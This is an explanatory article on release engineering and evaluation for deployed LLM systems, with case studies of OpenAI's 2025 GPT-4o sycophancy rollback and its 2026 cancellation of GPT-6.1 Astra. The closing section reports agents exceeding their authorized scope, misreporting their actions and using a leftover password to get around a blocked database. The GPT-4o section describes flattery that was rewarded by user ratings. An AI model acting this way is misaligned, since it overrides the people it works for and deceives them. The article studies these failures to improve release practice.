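# Release engineering for deployed LLM systems

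## Software releases and what changes with a language model

Release engineering is the branch of software engineering that gets changes from developers to users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's published guidance on running large services, applies the term to everything involved in getting code from a repository into a running production system. In practice, this means deciding when to release a changed version, monitoring it in production, and withdrawing it if it fails. This work matters because, in Google's experience, most incidents begin when someone deploys new code or configuration.

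A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text in response to its input. An LLM system is a product built around such a model, such as a customer support assistant or a coding assistant. It includes the model, its instructions, the surrounding code, the tools it can call and the servers that run it. Developers change these systems as often as other software, but the usual release steps catch fewer of their failures.

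### The path of an ordinary change

Suppose a programmer at an online shop rewrites the function that calculates delivery charges. She commits the new code to version control, which stores every past state of the program and records who changed what. A colleague reviews the change before it joins the main copy, which should catch mistakes that a careful reader can see in the code. If a problem appears later, engineers can use the record to find the change that caused it. Google's *Release Engineering* also requires that two people who build the program from the same revision on different machines get identical results. Otherwise, customers may receive a different program from the one the engineers tested.

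Automated tests come next. One gives the function a two-kilogram parcel bound for Lisbon and checks that it returns €9.40. Such tests catch errors in any behavior that somebody thought to write down. The results then go to a release gate, a rule fixed in advance that blocks the candidate (the changed version) unless it meets stated thresholds. The gate should stop a hurried team from releasing a version with a known failure. Google's *Testing for Reliability* treats a bug caught by blocking a release as having zero repair time, because it never reaches users.

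Tests cover only the inputs that their writers imagined. In a shadow test, which Google calls traffic teeing, the shop sends copies of real requests to the candidate and discards its answers. The baseline, the version now in use, keeps serving customers. This should catch failures on real inputs, such as addresses without a postcode, before they affect customers. A shadow test can also mislead. For example, if the candidate shares a cache with the live version, the copied requests distort the measurements of its speed.

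A canary rollout gives the candidate to a small share of users and compares results before widening the share. It should catch defects that appear only under real use, and it limits the harm while the team looks for them. Google gives an example in which the candidate fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises to only 1%. That rate may be mistaken for background noise, so engineers need separate figures for the two versions. Google also warns against comparing the service before and after a release, because customers behave differently on Mondays and Sundays.

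Once everyone has the new version, production monitoring measures how it handles real traffic. Only this monitoring can catch slow leaks, rare cases and the effects of changes in the outside world. Rolling back, or returning users to the earlier version, limits how long a failure lasts, but it can also fail. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a release that starts compressing the data it saves. After a rollback, the old version cannot read what the new one wrote. Amazon splits such a change into two releases. The first enables every server to read the new format, and the second, usually some days later, starts writing it. Its engineers also rehearse the rollback in a test environment. Some changes can be undone more quickly with feature flags, which AWS's *Implement change* describes. These settings let a team switch a feature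 off while leaving the new software in place.

### One line in a system prompt

The same shop runs a support assistant on a model it rents from another company. The assistant has a system prompt, the standing instructions the operator gives the model before the user's first message. Customers have complained about long answers, so a product manager adds one line asking for short, friendly answers.

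If the team keeps the prompt in version control, the record works as well as before, but review does not. A programmer can read the delivery function and work out what it will do, but nobody can read a line in a prompt and work out which answers will lose a warning that the customer needed. In a small experiment reported in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models on a desktop computer and scored each model on 30 cases per task. With one of them, Qwen 2.5, the rules raised the number of passes from 4 to 22 on extracting data into a strict format, but cut it from 26 to 9 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. Commey ran each case once, wrote both the prompts and the tests, and used models far weaker than those that companies now deploy, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current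 products. It matters more that the same rules helped one task and hurt the other, because a reviewer who had tried them only on extraction would have approved them.

A language model's answer has no single correct value, such as €9.40, for an automated test to check against. A customer who asks whether she can return opened headphones could receive a correct answer in many different wordings. The wording can also vary between runs on the same question. Commey notes that this happens even when a team sets the model's randomness to zero, because of numerical differences in the hardware and the way servers group requests. The team therefore tests properties of the answer, such as whether it states the return period, or whether it declines when the documents give no answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of such cases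 whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or the document collection changes significantly. For qualities that simple code cannot check, many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs and makes errors of its own. Scoring a candidate by any method on a fixed set of cases before users see it is called offline evaluation.

The release threshold also has to allow for noise, because an assistant that passes 94 of 100 test cases today may pass 92 tomorrow with nothing changed. A small real loss can therefore go unnoticed. Running the tests also costs money. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an analytics agent at Meta (an agent is an LLM system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps) whose full test set was expensive to rerun at each change. With 200 adaptively chosen questions, 38.5% of a full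 run, the team could estimate the full score with an average error of about one percentage point, though it adopted simpler fixed subsets for everyday use. A subset that estimates the full score accurately offers less protection against a prompt line that damages one narrow group of questions, because the subset may contain none of them.

A shadow test of the assistant works well for a customer's first message but badly after that, because the customer is then replying to the baseline's answer, not the candidate's. If the assistant can issue refunds, the team also has to replace the shadow copy's refund tool with a dummy, or the copy will pay out real money.

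The main problem during the canary rollout is that bad answers raise no error. For an ordinary web service, Google recommends watching response codes and response time, because users usually have a problem when either gets worse. A fluent but false statement about the returns policy still arrives with a success code. It is also shorter, so it probably arrives a little sooner, and the new line looks like an improvement on those two measures. Production monitoring misses these answers too. The team has to rely on complaints, repeat contacts and transfers to human staff, all of which come late and also have other causes.

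Deleting the line takes a few seconds but may not bring back the old behavior. Commey writes that model providers update their models often, sometimes without an explicit version. Version pinning, which fixes a dependency at a named version until its user chooses to change it, protects the shop for as long as the provider offers it and keeps that version running. Conversations that began under the new line are the counterpart to Amazon's compressed files. They still contain the answers produced under that line, and the restored assistant will continue from them, including any promise it should not have made.

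### The parts of an LLM system and the right combination

The system prompt is part of the application layer, which is everything the product team writes around the model. Other parts of the system are outside this layer, and each can change while the rest stay the same.

| Part | Example of a change | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers, learned in training, that fix the model's behavior) | A retrained model replaces the old one | Model provider |
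| System prompt | The line about short answers | Product team |
| Application code | The program drops older messages from long conversations | Product team |
| Retrieval index (the searchable store of documents from which the system fetches passages for the model) | A new returns policy enters the store | Product team or the owner of the documents |
| Tools | The refund function requires an extra field | Product team or another department |
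| Serving software (the programs that run the model on its hardware) | A faster numerical routine | Model provider |
| Sampling and reasoning settings (how randomly the model picks words, and how long it works before answering) | A lower reasoning level to save time | Product team, or the provider through its defaults |

Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing the model itself. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested the model Opus 4.6 in two agent programs on 94 tasks drawn from companies' own work. The model scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex.

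A rollback therefore has to restore a combination of parts. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) lists the successive versions of a card delivery support agent at the bank Nubank. The third version ran on GPT-5.1 with new prompt rules for routing, personalization and concise replies. The fourth ran on GPT-5.2 and gained tools to look up and update a customer's address. If the fourth version had misbehaved, restoring only the third version's prompt would have left GPT-5.2 running on instructions written for GPT-5.1 before the address tools existed, a combination nobody had tested. For ordinary software, Google puts one label on the packages of code and configuration that belong together, so that engineers can fetch the matching set. A team that rents its model can label its own parts and record the model's name, but it usually cannot label the provider's serving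 software.

Engineers met much of this before language models were common. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summed up their experience at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change to one alters the influence of the others, and even an improvement in data from another team can harm the system that uses it. They suggested using frozen, versioned copies of such data. Two years later, in *The ML Test Score*, Breck, Cai and colleagues drew on similar experience to list 28 tests of production readiness, including canary rollouts for new models and regular practice at rolling back. They interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One team had tried a canary rollout once, without tools to support it, and found the experience so painful that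 it would never do another. Many systems in that period made predictions that could soon be checked, such as whether a person would click on an advertisement, while a support conversation seldom gives so clear a result.

### Why an offline score can differ from production quality

An offline score measures how the candidate behaves on the chosen cases under test conditions. People who know the product often write these cases, but customers write differently, pasting in whole order confirmations and asking about two parcels at once. Test sets also become outdated. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) cites work in which conversations from 2023 and 2024 predicted a model's later behavior less well than recent ones did.

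Many test sets consist of single questions, so they don't measure how a model performs later in a conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, and every model scored lower after the first turn. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 on a 100-point scale between the first question and the second. Newer models still show the effect. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and the highest-scoring model lost 5.4 points on average when the question was given piece by piece over a conversation. Methods with similar scores on single questions declined by different amounts, so the single-question score did not reliably predict the loss.

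The answers users get also affect what they ask next. Li gives an example with invented numbers, in which 100 people use each of two models to draft emails. Everyone starts with a routine request, and both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. The better model's drafts are usually excellent, and an excellent draft encourages its user to try something difficult next. In the second round, the better model therefore faces 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model faces 10 difficult requests and 80 routine ones. The better model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests, against 30% for the weaker, and the two are equal on routine ones. Yet the better model's success rate over both rounds is 81.1%, and the weaker model's is 86.65%. An offline evaluation on identical requests would favor the better model, while a live comparison of success rates would favor the weaker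 one. A live comparison can also make a new model look better than it is. If the shop's curt new answers drive away customers with hard problems, the average will rise. Li shows that the two methods must agree on which model is better when the offline difference is large compared with the shift in users' requests and the unevenness of the new model's performance.

Some teams try to reproduce these reactions by having another language model play the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations understated how well agents did with real people on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Nubank uses simulation more narrowly, to pick candidates for a live test. Alcobaça and colleagues, some of whom work for the company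 that makes the simulator, report that simulated and real scores ranked four released versions similarly. In a later live comparison, a model chosen with the simulator's help raised the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points. These results are good evidence that simulation can filter candidates, but four versions are too few to show that it could replace the live test.

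The remaining difference is in serving conditions. An evaluation script may call the model directly and bypass the code that shortens long conversations, or it may run at night on lightly loaded servers. Nubank's simulator answers the agent's tool calls with made-up results, which leaves the bank's real systems untested. Breck and colleagues found an older form of this problem, in which the code that prepared data for training gave different values from the code used live. This caused faults at many teams, and few of them tested for it.

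### Three recurring problems

A silent regression is a drop in quality that follows a change but raises no error, and that nobody announces or notices at first. For example, after a shop instructs its LLM assistant to be brief, the assistant stops mentioning that customers cannot return opened headphones. Customers send them back anyway, and warehouse staff discover the problem three weeks later.

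Cost varies unpredictably because providers bill by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and the number of tokens depends on what the model does. The assistant may search the shop's documents once for one customer's question and twenty times for another's. A change that leads it to search again before each reply can double the bill for some conversations without changing the answers.

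The remaining problem is the policy violation, an output or action that breaks a rule the operator has set for the system. For example, the assistant has been told to be friendly, so it grants an upset customer a refund after the shop's thirty-day limit. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) records a case in which a prompt update removed a firm reminder of policy and measured violations rose from 0.00 to 0.12. An automated gate detected the rise because someone had already written a check for violations, and the developers reversed the change. The gate would not detect violations of a rule that is written only in the prompt and has no check.

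## How teams evaluate and release LLM systems today

A release gate applies only the checks that somebody has written, and many teams have written few. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what they do instead. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilot. The agents did work such as preparing insurance approvals and diagnosing server failures. The researchers also ran an online survey of 47 optional questions, advertised at events for agent builders, in an online course and through professional networks. They received 306 valid responses and drew their main results from the 86 that described a system in production or pilot use.

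### Human review and limits on autonomy

Thirty-one respondents said how they evaluate their agents, and each could name several methods. Human review was the most common, at 74%, followed by LLM judges at 52% and fixed rules at 42%. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 worked without a benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which split live users between two versions. The other five built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also kept human reviewers. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts checked the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others.

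The 74% figure includes experts who approve an agent's suggestions in daily use, so it does not measure testing before release. An engineer who reviews a proposed repair protects only that server, and the team learns whether the latest version makes worse proposals only if somebody records the approvals and compares versions. The interviewed teams mostly lacked offline evaluation, but many had other safeguards.

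One such safeguard was to restrict what the agent could do. Among 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. Six let their agents read data but not change anything, and three ran them in an isolated copy of the real environment. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who can report a mistake to a colleague. These limits reduce the harm from a bad release but do not help a team notice one.

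The sample cannot show how common these practices are across the industry. Pan and colleagues looked for systems that had reached users, so they missed teams whose agents failed or never launched. Many participants came from the researchers' own networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. With only 31 people, the true share using human review could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, even if they had been chosen at random. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of prevalence.

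### Evidence from 2026

*AlphaEval* surveyed 27 of the 50 companies it invited from a startup accelerator's network in December 2025 and January 2026. It asked how confident they were that a new version was better after a model update or prompt change. Seventeen had low confidence, two had none and seven had high confidence. Seven of the 27 had no explicit evaluation criteria, and nine inspected a small set of sample answers by hand. Only three had a structured test set with automated scoring, though six others used feedback from A/B tests. Most of these companies were small or young, so the results provide little evidence about large ones.

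Teams can also overstate or understate their practices in self-reports, so direct evidence is useful. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined the public files of 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional software tests in 137 projects, but evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks in only 78. Only eight had tests specifically for hostile inputs, such as a web page with planted text that tries to redirect the agent. Developers may not run everything in a repository before a release, and they may keep other tests private. Still, the difference between 137 and 78 suggests that these developers know how to test software but often don't test the part that involves the model.

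The strongest sign of change comes from people who build coding agents. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organizations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. Many teams now define their evaluation early and use it to decide what to change next. One had a data science team that ran evaluations after every deployment. However, 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and coding is unusually easy to check because code can be compiled and tested within minutes. When an AI agent handles insurance, a mistake may be noticed only when a patient's approval is delayed. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, 59.8% of organizations that evaluate their agents use human review and 53.3% use LLM judges, figures similar to those of Pan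 and colleagues.

### Criteria drift

Engineers had trouble predicting how their models would behave in production even before language models became common. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 engineers who trained, deployed and monitored machine-learning models in many industries. A later version of the study is titled *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). Those engineers regularly retrained their own models. Most teams in the newer studies rent a model and change the instructions they give it, so they can produce a new version much faster than they can assess it.

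In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira present EvalGen, a tool that helps people write evaluation criteria and turn them into automatic checks, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. They noticed a circular problem, which they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also find out what their criteria are by grading outputs. Some criteria depend on the particular outputs people see.

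Suppose a reviewer at an online shop grades answers about returns, and her only rule is that an answer must state the 30-day limit. The twelfth answer states it correctly, but only at the end, after four paragraphs of apology, so she adds a rule that the limit must come near the start. Her first eleven grades now follow a different standard from the rest. She could hardly have written the new rule beforehand, because she had not imagined an answer like that.

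A specification therefore cannot be complete before anyone has seen outputs, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to fix a release threshold in advance. A team can freeze its criteria for one release, grade both the candidate and the baseline by them, and revise them before the next. If it revises them midway, it has to grade the baseline again, or the new version may look worse only because the reviewer has become stricter. The coding-agent builders surveyed by Lyu and colleagues favored both parts of this approach: 75% rated it effective to decide how to check a task before assigning it, and 78.2% rated it effective to layer evaluations and keep updating them.

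### How Airbnb sped up its evaluation

Much of the difficulty can come from the evaluation system itself, as it did at Airbnb. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht describes how engineers there rebuilt their system. The company adjusts its models with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. Training a large adapter took days and a full retraining took weeks, so a bug could remain in the product until the next release.

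The measurements were also too noisy to show whether a small fix had worked. Language models wrote the reference answers and graded the candidates. When the team regenerated the references for identical inputs, about three-quarters came out differently. The same judge's scores moved by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the improvements the team hoped to detect were only 1% to 3%. A two-point gain could have come from a better model, variation in the judge's scores or new references.

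The team's main remedy was to store every reference answer, along with every score for a given output, judge setting and metric. When a candidate produces an output that the judge has already scored, the system reuses the old score. More than half of the outputs from different candidates were identical, so this removed much of the noise and expense. An evaluation that crashes at example 8,000 can also resume from there.

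With faster evaluation, the team could release smaller fixes. For a single bug, it trains a very small adapter in under an hour on one GPU and leaves the existing weights unchanged. The fix must cause no regression in expert-reviewed areas, and people review any outputs that the system marks as highly uncertain. The team then releases it through a canary rollout with automatic rollback. The whole process takes less than a day. Small fixes can interfere with one another, so the team merges those that affect the same inputs and retrains when too many accumulate.

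Airbnb's engineers found that components that passed their own tests could still fail when combined. They now run a small set of inputs through the entire system for every release candidate. The set reflects ordinary traffic but includes extra cases from rare languages and past incidents. It has to catch faults such as a preprocessing step that cuts off text the model needs.

The account convincingly describes how to make evaluation repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that releases improved. If the judge misgrades an answer once, the system stores the wrong score and returns it every time. The reduction from weeks to a day also compares a full retraining with a patch for one bug. Saberidokht does not say how many bad releases the new process caught or missed. A team that rents its model could store scores and run the end-to-end test in the same way, but it may be unable to train adapters.

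### Why ad hoc practice persists

Two studies asked teams what gets in their way. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and analyzed 182 survey responses about LLM products. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, most of whom built on rented models. Participants in both studies described their own obstacles, and neither study compared similar teams with and without a given obstacle, so the results can show which complaints are common but not how much each obstacle holds teams back.

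Thirteen of the 19 practitioners struggled to define what they should measure. One practitioner's team settled on "groundedness", or whether the supplied documents support an answer, because her colleagues rejected it less than any other measure. At Microsoft, 36.7% of respondents agreed that it was hard to determine what counts as a correct answer. This difficulty explains why teams lack scores for tone or helpfulness, but it is a poor reason to lack checks on firm rules. A shop can test whether its assistant offers refunds after the 30-day limit without deciding how friendly the assistant should be.

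Labeled test data can be slow and expensive to produce. Two teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues spent months collecting and labeling it. Practitioners told van der Maden and colleagues that specialists are expensive to recruit, and one said that in-house testers found the work boring. Running the tests also costs money, and one coding-agent builder said that a full run for every code change would be prohibitively expensive. The evidence that cost limits testing is strong in specialist fields. Cost matters less for a first set of 50 cases drawn from support tickets, which many teams could afford.

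Automated grading with LLMs would ease the labeling problem if people trusted it. In the Microsoft survey, 65.6% agreed that evaluations using LLMs were unreliable and often needed several attempts, one of the highest figures for any complaint. Eighteen of the 20 coding-agent builders said they lacked a trustworthy signal of quality, though they also blamed outdated tests and agents that behave differently from run to run. The unreliability of LLM judges is a good reason to keep people involved in grading, but it can't explain why a team has no fixed test cases, and only three of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees used LLM judges.

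**Restricted access to user data.** At Microsoft, 42.1% of respondents agreed that they relied heavily on synthetic test cases because they had limited access to real data. Privacy rules can also make it slower to find faults after release, as Anthropic found when it investigated problems with Claude in 2025. These restrictions are most serious for products that handle medical or financial records, but teams cannot simply remove them because they protect users.

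One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that when evaluators report a problem late in development, everybody decides to release anyway and deal with it later. OpenAI likewise overruled the doubts of expert testers before a GPT-4o update in 2025. These are individual cases, and ordinary software teams face the same pressure to release. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer describes how, for more than a decade, the company repeatedly rushed out features for its mobile app, saw quality slip, and moved people back to quality work. Pressure alone therefore does not explain why teams test the model less than the code around it. It probably does more damage with LLM systems because the evidence against a release is easier to dispute.

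**Unclear ownership.** In 19 of the 27 startups surveyed for *AlphaEval*, developers did the testing as a side task, and only five had dedicated testers. Even when a team has results, nobody may be responsible for acting on them. One practitioner asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?", and colleagues would not say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning results into improvements, partly because they could not tell from a low score whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault. A team can still refuse a release without knowing the cause of a failure if somebody has set a threshold and has the authority to enforce it.

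**Opaque providers.** When a provider changes a rented model, earlier test results describe a system that no longer exists. At Microsoft, 40.4% reported difficulty with evaluation after moving to another model. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept older models running because newer ones broke its agent. Tests are more work to maintain when models change, but they are also more useful, because a team without a fixed set of test cases cannot quickly find out what changed.

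Ownership of the release decision and the lack of a score threshold for blocking a release deserve more attention than they usually get. Better judges or cheaper labels would produce more scores, but that would not prevent a bad release if nobody at the company has agreed to block a release over a low score.

### When informal judgment is enough

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal testing is a necessary adaptation to products whose quality depends on context, and that better metrics will not replace it. Twelve of their interviewees began with "vibe checks", in which they try a system and form an impression before choosing any metrics. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompts for different characters, read the answers aloud and recorded marks in a large spreadsheet. She judged whether each character sounded like a real person, which no common automated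 metric would have measured. Informal testing also helps a team discover what to measure, which is consistent with criteria drift.

Informal evaluation is easiest to justify for a prototype, or for a tool that a few colleagues use to draft text they will read before sending. They know what a good draft looks like, they see every mistake, and a bad version wastes a few minutes of their time. A formal test set might take longer to build than the product will be in use. One interviewee said evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake".

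That reasoning fails when users cannot recognize a bad answer. A customer who reads a false returns policy has no reason to doubt it, and one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a clinical report. The reasoning also fails when an agent can send money or delete files without approval, because restoring an earlier prompt does not undo the harm.

Light manual testing can become inadequate as a product gains users, even if the product itself doesn't change. Suppose a new version gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 100. A developer who tries 20 conversations has about an 82% chance of seeing no harmful answer. At ten conversations a day, users would get about one harmful answer every ten days, but at 10,000 a day they would get about 100 daily. Human approval also becomes less reliable once there are more outputs than reviewers can read carefully.

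Informal impressions are also hard to compare because, as *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out, people try different tasks and judge the answers from their own perspectives. A developer working alone may remember how last week's version behaved. But when several people change the prompt, the model and the tools every week, each compares the candidate with a different memory of the baseline. The team then needs at least a saved set of cases, both versions' answers to them, and a named person who can block the release.

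## Two OpenAI launch decisions: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

Whoever has the authority to block a release must decide which objections justify doing so. OpenAI faced this question twice. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o although some of its expert testers felt that something was off, and it began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before launch because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two internal evaluations. The public evidence only partly supports the idea that OpenAI was applying a lesson from GPT-4o when it cancelled Astra.

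### The training changes behind the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a postmortem published on May 2, 2025, is the fullest account of the GPT-4o launch decision. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

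OpenAI improves a released model through further training. Its engineers develop many small adjustments, test each one separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate that model for launch. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

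The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

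An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer two points above a flattering one. The new ratings signal favors the flattering answer by 1 point, and two other changes favor it by 0.7 and 0.6. If an engineer tests any of these changes alone, the frank answer still scores at least a point higher. With all three in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 points, and training makes it more common. Tests of the separate changes could not have revealed this, for the same reason that Airbnb's engineers now run tests through their whole system. Catching the problem would have required testing the combined model for flattery.

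### The checks and their power to block

OpenAI evaluated the combined model thoroughly by most teams' standards. A bad result on some of its checks could stop a launch, while a bad result on others could not.

| Check in April 2025 | What it covered | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness and described no blocking threshold |
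| Expert testing, which staff called "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers used the model and judged how it behaved | Advisory |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Blocking |
| Evaluations of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception | The model's own misbehavior | Mainly a record of overall progress, seldom a direct reason to block |
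| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Evidence for the decision |

OpenAI also tested its most capable models and risky new products for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack them to find weaknesses.

The blocking checks were mostly designed to catch malicious use. Sycophancy harms users who want help, so an update could pass every check and still be unfit to release. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment evaluation for it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related subjects such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had reached the release process.

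The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the few users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update and, in its postmortem, called this the wrong decision.

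The A/B result deserved less weight than it received. Training had rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign of quality. A good result was weak independent evidence, because sycophancy could itself raise the ratings. Suppose a user writes after a quarrel with her manager that she will resign tonight. A model that praises her courage may get a thumbs-up at once, while one that asks about her savings may get none. If she regrets resigning a month later, the test will have ended too early to record it.

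In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This criticism was about training, but it applies equally to the A/B test. Averages may also have hidden the problem, because many requests, such as a question about a spreadsheet formula, give the model little opportunity for harmful flattery.

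The testers' doubts were at a disadvantage because supporters of the launch had scores and preference rates, while the testers had an impression they could not yet describe precisely. They had noticed something that no existing criterion covered, which is an early stage of the criteria drift that Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira describe. Nobody wrote a criterion for it before the launch.

### From rollout to rollback

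OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Over the following two days, its staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By April 27, they had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm.

On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Some users therefore had the update for about five days, although the new system prompt softened its effects for the last two. In its first statement, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

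A team can change a system prompt quickly, but this leaves the model's weights as they are, so the learned tendency to flatter remains. Restoring the old weights removes the cause but takes longer when hundreds of millions of people use the service. A team that has rehearsed both steps can use the prompt change to limit harm while it restores the weights.

The GPT-4o update reached everyone in about a day, and the fault became clear only over the next two days of monitoring. A longer canary rollout would have exposed fewer people to it, but only if the team had looked at the right evidence. The update would probably have passed a canary judged on thumbs ratings, as it had passed the A/B test. To catch the fault, staff would have had to read conversations and complaints from the canary group and compare them with those from people still using the baseline.

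OpenAI had also not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail. People who noticed a change in ChatGPT had no good description of what was different. This was a silent regression at launch, but it soon became known.

### What OpenAI promised

The postmortem lists changes to the release process. The most important is that OpenAI said it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testing in the final decision and add sycophancy evaluations to the process.

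OpenAI also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to better measure how well models follow the Model Spec. For some launches, it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early and give feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, while a thumbs-down rating gives no reason, but people who sign up for early access may differ from ordinary users. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

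Outsiders can check the promise about announcements by reading the release notes. The commitment to block launches is much harder to check because the postmortem does not specify how many testers must object, how serious their concern must be or who rules on a disagreement. A company could follow the new process, discuss the same doubts more carefully and still launch the same update.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

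In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the report, which drew at least partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

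Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to Pearl's account of the newspaper's description, the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Pearl emphasizes that this was a faulty product, with no sign that the model had developed a new tendency to escape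 human control.

The model had improved in one respect, which Pearl calls the fight against laziness. A lazy agent gives up or hands the work back when it meets an obstacle it could have overcome. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness in terms of how the model actually pursues tasks". For example, an agent repairing a payroll report for an accountant might find that it cannot open one of the databases. It could stop and ask for access, or it could use a password that a programmer left in an old file. Using the password finishes the job, so a measure of tasks completed without help would count it as a success.

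Both models therefore had a fault that could improve a measure of their usefulness. Flattery can raise user ratings, and acting without asking permission can raise the number of completed tasks. In 2026, however, OpenAI had separate evaluations for the side effects, so the safety staff had specific results to weigh against the model's improvement.

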